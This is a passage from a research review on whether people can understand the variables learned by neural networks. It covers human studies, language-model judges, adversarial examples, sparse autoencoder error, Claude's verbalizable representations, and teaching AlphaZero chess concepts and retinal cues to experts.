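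Ninety online workers took part in the main study on artificial data, 15 for each combination of task and data set. In the slider task on dSprites, each worker tried three models with five variables. One used the true factors as its variables, one was a variational autoencoder, and one was a plain autoencoder, which lacks the penalty that keeps variables close to a prior. A second group did the same with curves made by adding a straight line to a wave.

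| Model | Disentanglement score, dSprites | Targets matched, dSprites | Disentanglement score, curves | Targets matched, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |

The human results follow the same order as the disentanglement scores, which supports using those scores when the true factors are known. However, the scores are not a substitute for measuring human performance. The two variational autoencoders had the same disentanglement score, but participants rated the one for dSprites much harder to use (6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.1). One person in a small pilot said it was confusing that two of its sliders moved the figure diagonally.

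The plain autoencoder's 15% also shows that when people can't understand a variable, the factors it encodes may still be understandable. Every factor in dSprites is easy to recognise and name, yet people could hardly use variables that mixed these factors together.

Ross and colleagues compared their task with a more conventional one, in which participants looked at example pictures and guessed whether a hidden variable was low, medium or high. The conventional task did not clearly separate the models. In one version with the curves, participants were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Interviews suggested that participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the variable meant, so their accuracy did not necessarily measure understanding. Matching was sometimes trivially easy for the autoencoder because its examples looked alike. It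 could be nearly impossible for the true factors, because a rotation close to zero counts as "low" and one close to a full turn counts as "high", but the two look the same.

Participants in the slider task can also take a shortcut by watching the agreement percentage and pushing each slider in whichever direction raises it. Some did this when they could not work out what the sliders did, and found it slow. Ross and colleagues argue that understanding still explains most of the differences, because people who felt they understood a variable knew in advance which way to move it. Performance also improved most consistently with practice on the models that people found understandable.

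The researchers then tested handwritten digits, for which nobody has a list of the true factors. For models with five variables, they divided 105 workers among several models. Workers matched 38% of targets with a plain autoencoder and about 72% with a model trained with some labels so that the digit had its own control. The real gap may be larger, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. With ten variables, they kept only 42% of the people who tried the plain autoencoder, compared with 88% for the partly labelled model.

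Ten students also worked with the digit models while thinking aloud, and could write a name beside each slider. They often chose the same names for the partly labelled model's sliders, such as "rotate" and "thickness". Only 20% of them, on average, could name any of the plain autoencoder's variables. One student understood what certain sliders did but could not name the changes, because "there's not an agreed upon word for it". A test that asked only for names would have missed this student's understanding.

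Sliders become impractical with hundreds of variables, and the method needs a decoder that turns the variables back into something people can see.

### People and the concept names of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B has far too many named concepts to test with sliders. An automatic pipeline built its concept library by tagging passages of text, grouping similar tags and having a language model name most of the groups. Madsen and colleagues worried that the language model might have given fluent names to statistical patterns that no person would recognise, so they tested a sample of the names on people.

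Participants saw only a list of words that were unusually common in passages tagged with a concept. The list ranks each word w for concept c by its lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that makes up 0.2% of the text tagged with a concept and 0.01% of all text has a lift of 20. The researchers removed very rare words, which could otherwise get a high lift by chance.

They sampled 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. In the first phase, nine annotators wrote their own names for the word lists and rated from 1 to 5 whether each list formed a recognisable concept. Of 303 responses, 55% were a 4 or 5, 27% a 3, and 17% a 1 or 2. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, meaning that differences between the concepts accounted for about 43% of the variation in ratings. The rating percentages do not estimate the quality of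 the whole library, because science supplies 38% of the library's concepts but only ten of the 100 sampled, the same number as much smaller areas.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the same lists. They did not know where a name came from and never rated their own. This phase covered 34 concepts and produced 1,025 ratings.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
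|---|---|---|
| Automatic pipeline | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 | 402 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

Annotators gave the wrong names low scores, so they were not approving every plausible name. Madsen and colleagues compared the pipeline's names with human ones using a cumulative-link mixed model, which treats the ratings as ordered categories without assuming that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. The model also allows for differences between raters, concepts and individual names. The odds of a pipeline name getting a rating above any given level were 2.38 times those of a human name (95% credible interval 1.23 to 4.01). In the raw data, 79% of ratings for pipeline names were 4 or 5, compared with 63% for human names.

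A simulation estimated the study's power at above 0.99, meaning that it would almost always detect a difference of this size. This adds little to the result, because the simulation assumed the difference the study had just found. The researchers acknowledge more important limits. The study supports the pipeline's naming method but does not certify each concept. Some lists needed specialist knowledge that the annotators may have lacked, and annotators judged the names against word lists without seeing the original passages.

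The study also tested the variables' names, not the variables that Steerling-8B learned. The word lists came from text that a separate annotation system had tagged, so the results would have been the same even if Guide Labs had never trained the model. A variable called "academic publishers" could respond to something else without affecting any rating.

To check the variables, Madsen and colleagues compute which tokens each concept's direction makes more likely. For "academic publishers", "Wiley" and "paperback" would suggest a good match. A language model reads the concept's name, its description and these tokens, and rates the match from 1 to 5. Madsen and colleagues argue that the human study supports using this judge as a substitute for people. But the people in that study rated names against words from tagged text, not against tokens that a direction makes more likely. The judge is also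 the same Mistral model that wrote the first version of the names, so its ratings may repeat errors made in the naming.

Madsen and colleagues report that this rating, like the concept share, improves as training uses more computation. The 2023 forced-choice tests showed no such improvement for image models. This difference may be because Steerling-8B, unlike the image models, was designed to be interpretable. It may also be because a language model judged Steerling's variables, while people judged the image models.

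### Language models as judges

Language models have become common judges because a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features. The usual procedure begins by collecting passages in which a feature is active. One language model reads them and writes an explanation, such as "days of the week". A language model then uses the explanation to make predictions about other passages, and there are three common ways to score them:

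- In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score depends on the correlation with the actual values.
- In detection, it picks out the passages that contain tokens on which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses fuzzing, partly because earlier work found that fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores. Both scores are automated, so their correlation does not establish that either agrees with people. Direct comparisons with people are on a much smaller scale than the automated scoring. When Madsen and colleagues checked whether tags and concepts matched passages of text, a language model rated 2.93 million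 passages and human annotators rated 50.

Heap and colleagues asked whether a high score shows that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on versions saved before any training. The networks with random weights had learned nothing about language, but at the largest size their fuzzing scores overlapped with those of the trained network. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of single-layer networks had also found that the scores differed between random and trained networks.

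A further control shows that the high scores depend on the model representing an input token with the same numbers each time it appears. When Heap and colleagues replaced those numbers in a trained model with fresh random noise at every occurrence, scores fell almost to chance. A random network without this noise still gives the word "Monday" the same starting numbers each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is active mostly on "Monday".

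The features of random networks did tend to be simpler. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random networks, features continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. The fuzzing score does not reflect this difference, since "the word Monday" is an excellent explanation of a feature that responds only to that word.

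A human judge would probably give the "Monday" feature a high score too, so the random-network result is weak evidence that language models misjudge what people can recognise. It is much stronger evidence against treating recognisable features as a sign of what a network has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but restricted how the sparse autoencoders could learn. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points, and in a third, they fixed at random the part that determines when each feature is active. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features, the restricted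 versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

The version with limited movement is a less severe test than it may sound. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but a direction of length 1 at that limit still has a component of 0.6 at right angles to its start, which leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues still make a good case for reporting random baselines with these scores, because 0.90 is much less impressive compared with 0.87 than compared with chance.

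### Which ability each test measures

Most of these tests measure recognition, and several can give a misleading result for reasons unrelated to understanding.

| Test | Ability | Are people tested on a learned variable? | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | Recognising examples | Yes, through a topic's most probable words | The top words may not represent the whole topic |
| Forced choice between pictures | Recognising examples | Yes, one unit at a time | The network may spread a feature over many units |
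| Interactive reconstruction | Predicting the effect of a change | Yes, all variables together | People can follow the agreement percentage |
| Writing names beside sliders | Naming | Yes | People may understand a change but have no word for it |
| Writing names for Steerling's word lists | Naming | No, only on words from tagged text | The model's variable may not match the text |
| Rating names for Steerling's word lists | Recognising a suitable name | No, only on words from tagged text | A name can suit the words but not the variable |
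| Fuzzing and detection | Recognising examples, by a language model | No people take part | Features of random networks can also score well |

None of these tests measures whether people can predict a classifier's answer. Ross and colleagues note that studies of classifiers often do, by asking participants what a model will do in new cases. The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues came close to testing this for saliency maps, and its participants did little better than chance at identifying which part of the picture had mattered.

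Such a test is easy to design badly for concept-based models. If participants see each concept's value and weight, they can multiply and add the numbers to get the classifier's score, even if the concept names are meaningless. A better test would show them the weights and a new picture but hide the values, so that they had to judge how large or square the figure was before predicting the classifier's answer. Replacing the concept names with nonsense words for half the participants would show how much the names helped.

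## Whether networks use features people do not recognise

GlanceNets and Steerling-8B have unnamed variables by design, and people might understand everything those variables contain. The claim that some factors are opaque would have better support if ordinary networks, designed without such variables, also relied on properties that people do not recognise.

When nobody can interpret something in a network, there are four main explanations:

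- Missing name: people could recognise the property, but they have no word for it or have never looked for it.
- Poor decomposition: the network or the researcher's method has mixed several familiar properties or split one into pieces, as when a plain autoencoder scrambled the dSprites factors.
- Noise: the variable tracks nothing systematic.
- Foreign factor: the variable tracks something real that matches none of the observer's concepts.

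Only a foreign factor would show that the data contain something beyond the observer's concepts. A variable can be just as hard to use because it has no name or because the decomposition is poor, but a new word would fix the first problem and a better method would fix the second.

### Learning from changes nobody can see

The best-known evidence for foreign factors comes from adversarial examples. These are pictures that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, although a network now misclassifies them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the alterations contain information about real classes. One of their data sets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experiment had six steps:

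1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each photograph, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.
3. Adjust the pixels, within a small limit, to make the network classify the picture as a dog. To a person it still shows a cat.
4. Relabel the picture "dog".
5. Train a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

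The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The table also shows results for a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
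| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The lowest accuracies, which come from fixed target classes, are the strongest evidence that networks use features people do not recognise. When the target class is random, the alteration may also slightly strengthen visible properties of that class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that a network can gain a little test accuracy this way. Fixed targets rule out this explanation. If every cat is relabelled "dog", a network can fit the training labels by learning to call anything that looks like a cat a dog, but it will then get every real cat wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes, even though a visible and misleading cue was available.

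In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove such cues from the data. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from pictures altered to cause as many errors as possible. They adjusted an unrelated picture until this network's last-layer activations resembled those for a given training photograph, then gave the picture that photograph's label. An ordinary network trained on the resulting pictures was accurate and also resisted attacks. Vulnerability to adversarial examples therefore depends partly on which features the training data make useful.

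### Invisible or incomprehensible

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function of the picture x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

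Suppose an attacker can reduce y · f(x) by 0.5 for every picture. A feature whose average y · f(x) is 0.8 falls to 0.3 and still points to the correct class. A feature whose average is 0.3 falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong class, so it is useful but non-robust.

Neither definition mentions people. The paper's abstract nonetheless calls non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", an inference the experiments do not fully support. Suppose the camera that took most of the dog photographs added a pattern of vertical stripes too faint for people to see. The stripes would help a network identify dogs, and an attacker could add or erase them without anyone noticing. But people would easily understand the stripes if the contrast were turned up enough to reveal them. The relabelling experiment shows that networks can learn from features people do not see, which may include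 familiar properties that are too faint for the eye.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that these features help to predict the labels of natural pictures and are not just accidents of one training set. He suggests that people may fail to recognise them because human eyesight is not sharp enough, as with the stripes, or because people cannot grasp fine patterns spread over the whole image. A pattern that people cannot grasp would be a much better candidate for a foreign factor, because increasing the contrast would not help. The accuracies in the table are compatible with either reason.

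People can also make more sense of adversarial images than the word "incomprehensible" suggests. Buckner describes an experiment in which participants chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance. But participants who can pick the network's answer from a list might still be unable to name the feature or notice it unprompted.

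Buckner's call for a theory of artefacts also raises the possibility that the features arise from the way networks process pictures. A camera, for example, can produce lens flare, which is not part of the scene but reliably indicates a bright light nearby. If networks produce similar by-products, a learned variable could be predictive and opaque to people without corresponding to a separate generative factor in the world.

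Noise also explains some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a network but cannot be used to train another one to classify ordinary pictures. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, which can be true even if some adversarial examples do not exploit them.

### Features that share dimensions

More recent explanations attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), superposition is the norm in widely used networks. ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

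When directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up traces of the others. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the reading for feature j is

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of the directions for 50 other features. In an ordinary picture of a cat, two of the 50 might be active at strength 1, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "dog". An attacker who activates all 50 at strength 0.4 adds 50 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1, as much as the "dog" feature itself would at strength 1. Natural pictures rarely add this much because few features are active at once.

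Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that this interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Arora and colleagues (2026), reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability to these examples and an approximate measure of how many features share each dimension. The measure also fell under adversarial training. The correlation makes superposition a serious candidate for the cause, but adversarial training could reduce both vulnerability and feature sharing without one causing the other.

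If superposition is the cause, every feature involved could be familiar to people, such as fur or wheels. The alteration would look meaningless because it weakly activates many of these features at once. The apparently foreign feature would then be a mix of familiar ones that the analysis had failed to separate.

An explanation based on superposition must also account for why the relabelled pictures taught a new network to recognise real dogs. If the overlaps were accidents of the first network, the alterations made using it would contain nothing that another network could use. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered pictures, and those that learned most were also the ones most often fooled by the first network's adversarial examples. Different networks must therefore have something in common. They may arrange overlapping features in similar ways because they learn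 from the same kind of data, or they may share the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues propose, or both.

### A familiar answer from unfamiliar evidence

Medical scans provide different evidence, because nobody has altered them to fool a network. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans in which specialists cannot see it. On chest x-rays, the area under the curve was between 0.91 and 0.99. This is the probability that a network ranks a random patient from a given racial group above a random patient from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from body-mass index alone, one possible clue, reached only 0.55. The networks also worked on scans from data sets they had not been trained on, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

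Doctors understand what the network predicts in this case, because self-reported race is a social category that patients can state on a form. They do not understand the evidence for it in the x-ray. A concept-based model could therefore have a variable with a correct and familiar name whose value no user could check by looking at the image. Alignment measures would not reveal this, because they compare the variable with labels.

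The definition of an understandable factor as one that an observer can recognise and name assumes that an observer who can do one can also do the other. Here the specialist can name the factor but cannot recognise it from this input, although they could learn the answer at once by asking the patient. Whether a factor is understandable therefore depends on the information available to the observer as well as their vocabulary.

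Some of the evidence may be ordinary. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-Rays*, found that technical settings for taking and processing the images affect the networks' predictions, partly because of biases in the clinical data sets. Radiologists understand such settings, even if they do not look for them when reading a scan. The remaining evidence could be another overlooked property, a combination of many weak and familiar cues, or an anatomical pattern for which nobody has a concept. The networks could be highly accurate in any of these cases, so the result shows that specialists do not currently recognise the evidence, but not whether they lack the concepts to describe any of it.

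### What sparse autoencoders leave over

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model never add up exactly to the model's activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what remains:

error = activation − reconstruction

One study compared the errors of many autoencoders on about 247,000 activations from three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each autoencoder, the study fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. These maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, and similar maps predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in its squared size.

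Suppose an autoencoder fails to explain 20% of the variation in the activations, and the linear map predicts half of the error. Then 10% of the variation is linear error and 10% is nonlinear error. A feature missing from the dictionary can contribute to the linear part, because a linear map can pick out its fixed direction. Larger dictionaries learn more of these features. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active features per token did not change.

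When Engels and colleagues inserted the reconstructions into the language models, predictions became worse, and each part of the error accounted for a share of the damage roughly proportional to its size. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same contexts as smaller ones, which shows that the errors were systematic. Both findings are evidence against the idea that the error is only noise, although some of it could still be.

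Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less well and found less interpretable features. This would be expected if the nonlinear part contained factors foreign to human concepts, but also if it contained familiar factors that a sparse sum of directions describes poorly. Earlier work cited in the paper found circular representations in two language models. A circle needs at least two dimensions, just as rotation in dSprites needed two variables, so a method that treats each feature as a separate direction will describe it badly.

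Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error also suggest a problem with the decomposition. Choosing the best feature activations for each input, instead of using the autoencoder's encoder, reduced the error only slightly. Adding information from autoencoder features for earlier parts of the network reduced it more, so at least some of the error is related to features that another autoencoder had already found.

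The share of dictionary features that people cannot describe is a poor estimate of how much of a language model is opaque. That share depends on who judges the descriptions and what standard they use. It also depends on the autoencoder, since a feature that people cannot describe in one dictionary may not exist in another. Average interpretability scores do not give the share, because an average can hide a minority of features that nobody can describe. These scores can also be high for random networks.

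### What a language model can put into words

Activations can also be divided by whether the model is able to report what they represent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that Claude, Anthropic's language model, is disposed to express in words even if it is not about to do so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to the hidden state h in one layer affects the final layer's state, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 passages gives a matrix for each layer:

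J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying a hidden state by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In a single passage, a representation of France might raise the score of "Paris" only because the question is about capitals. Averaging over many passages tends to cancel out such special uses, leaving the words that the representation generally makes more likely.

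The method gives each token its own direction in every layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the verbalizable part, or J-space, as all sums of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. They limit the number of directions because there are more tokens than dimensions, so without a limit the directions could reproduce activations that have nothing to do with reportable words.

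To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers swapped one for another. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required a similar intermediate step, the swap produced the corresponding new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

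The researchers also tested whether the effect was specific to the verbalizable part or whether any representation of a spider would produce it. They averaged activations from prompts that implied the same concept to get a representation that did not depend on the lens. They split this representation into a J-space part, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Exchanging only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Exchanging only the remainder did so in 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the verbalizable part.

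The J-space is small. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explain. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that 25 may be an overestimate, because several tokens can describe the same thing. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. In the same commentary, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings in an open-weights model.

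Activations outside the J-space support much of the model's routine work. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero and impaired translation and summarising, but hardly affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions or judge whether a text was positive or negative.

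### Verbalizable and understandable

The 90% of the model outside the J-space, its verbalizable part, is not necessarily opaque to people. The fact that a passage is in Spanish is just as easy to understand when the model uses it to choose the next word as when the model reports it. Gurnee and colleagues also examined features from sparse autoencoders. Excluding features that simply trigger the next word, no more than about 15% in any layer were closely aligned with the J-space. The others included features for the loop variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation and the section headings of academic papers. People can describe all of these features, which lie outside the J-space because the model uses them for bookkeeping.

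Some concepts are missing from the J-space only because the lens has one direction per token, and a token may be just a piece of a word. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built another lens from activations recorded just before each of about 12,700 common words. The second lens recovered both words in full and worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens.

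At some positions, the researchers could make no sense of the highest-scoring tokens. They do not know whether these tokens reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name or real content that they failed to recognise, and they did not measure how often this happens. The lens is badly suited to distinguishing these possibilities because it can only return existing tokens, so both noise and a concept foreign to people would appear as an odd assortment of familiar words.

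Even a clear word may explain only part of what the model has done. In one example, the lens shows Claude identifying a protein's biological function from its raw amino acid sequence. A biologist can understand the function's name and check it in a database. But as with the x-rays, the biologist cannot learn from the name which pattern in the sequence led the model to it.

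## Teaching people factors they did not understand

Specialists cannot see a patient's race in a chest x-ray, but perhaps only because nobody has taught them what to look for. If training can make such a factor recognisable, then whether a factor is understandable or opaque depends on the person and can change over time. Researchers have tried this kind of teaching in chess and medicine.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

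AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses this output to compare possible lines of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from the network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched the network's late layers for concepts that people do not have. Late layers tend to contain more complex concepts. In a different chess network, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

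Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. For a given position, they take the line of play that AlphaZero rates best and a line that it rates lower, and run both through the network. They then solve

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after move t of the better and the weaker line. The solution vector represents something the better line has more of throughout, such as active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries makes most of them zero. An all-zero vector would also satisfy the inequalities as written, so the search needs another requirement, such as a minimum difference between the lines.

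Schut and colleagues took the positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This selection favoured ideas the program had learned late in training. Many of the resulting directions still represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so they used two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the researchers collected "prototypes", positions in which that direction separates the best line from a weaker one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20% of these positions. It trained to imitate the final version on some prototypes, and the researchers then tested it on others it had not seen. Students learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.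 This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. It measured how accurately the main directions in each set of activations could reproduce the concept:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if this number was positive no matter how many directions they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

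A positive score means that AlphaZero's games represent the concept better than human games do, though human games may still contain it. Even a concept that never appeared in human games might be easy to understand, since players may know a plan and reject it as too risky. Schut and colleagues report that activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions of one late layer, compared with 7,857 for human games. This 5% difference suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but it doesn't show that people would find it hard to understand.

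### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each received three or four concepts, different from the other players'. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, and nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

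| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls totaling 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the concepts. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

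Even if the improvement was not luck, the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts, and the study had no control group to test this. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for top players, who routinely search for moves that are not obvious. However, student networks trained on one concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, which gives some reason for concern. A better experiment would teach each grandmaster half of the concepts and then test all the concepts. Improvement on the untaught half would measure the general effect.

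It is also unclear whether the players learned the intended concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a slow regrouping and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four, but Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. A player could therefore have found AlphaZero's move without grasping what connects the positions for AlphaZero.

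Many of the component ideas were also familiar to grandmasters, who know how to provoke a weakness and when to give up material, but the combination was surprising. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can learn new uses of known ideas than that they can learn a completely unfamiliar concept.

### Training people to see what a network uses

Medical images allow a cleaner test because the correct answer does not depend on the network's output. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It identified the patient's sex correctly 86.5% of the time, although clinicians knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas. On 252 photographs from an eye clinic, its accuracy was 78.6%. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific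 patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot identify sex from such photographs better than chance.

Researchers led by Ipek Oruç wanted to find out what such a network uses and teach it to people. They trained a network, studied visualisations of what influenced its answers and turned their observations into hypotheses (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2023). According to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, male eyes tend to have more blood vessels, and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

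The team then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the new features. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 non-experts. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute (2024) reports that both groups' scores rose from about 50% to about 66%. The ophthalmologists' gain was large compared with the spread of their scores (2.63 standard deviations).

Even after rising to 66%, people's accuracy was still well below the 86.5% of the other team's network, although the photographs differed. Oruç thinks there are more differences between male and female eyes still to be discovered. These ophthalmologists can now partly recognise the factor, which fits poorly with a theory in which every factor must be either understandable or opaque.

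In a smaller study, *From AI to Eye* (2024), a network identified sex from knee x-rays with 96% accuracy. Six readers studied x-rays labelled with the patient's sex. Three also saw maps of the regions that mattered to the network, made by covering parts of the image and recording the effect on its output. The readers' average accuracy rose from 62% to 77% when they were tested two weeks later on 50 new x-rays. The delay makes a short-lived effect less likely. But all six readers learned from labelled x-rays, so their combined average does not show whether the maps helped.

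Anyone can understand retinal cues like "darker" and "more blood vessels" without learning new concepts, but doctors had not connected these properties with sex. The network's evidence had been partly opaque because people had overlooked it.

### New words for machine concepts

Oruç's team could describe its cues in ordinary language, but Schut and colleagues had no adequate description of AlphaZero's concepts, so they taught them through examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines should develop new words for concepts that only one side has.

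There are several arguments for coining new words for factors people don't yet understand. A short word makes a complex concept easier to refer to and can be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat". A useful word leaves out most details while still excluding most things. A full description of a network's computation is too detailed, and a record of its outputs is too general. A new word also discourages false assumptions. Researchers once found a single variable in a language model that tracked positive and negative sentiment fairly well. Calling it "sentiment_M" instead of "sentiment" reminds readers that it may not match the human concept.

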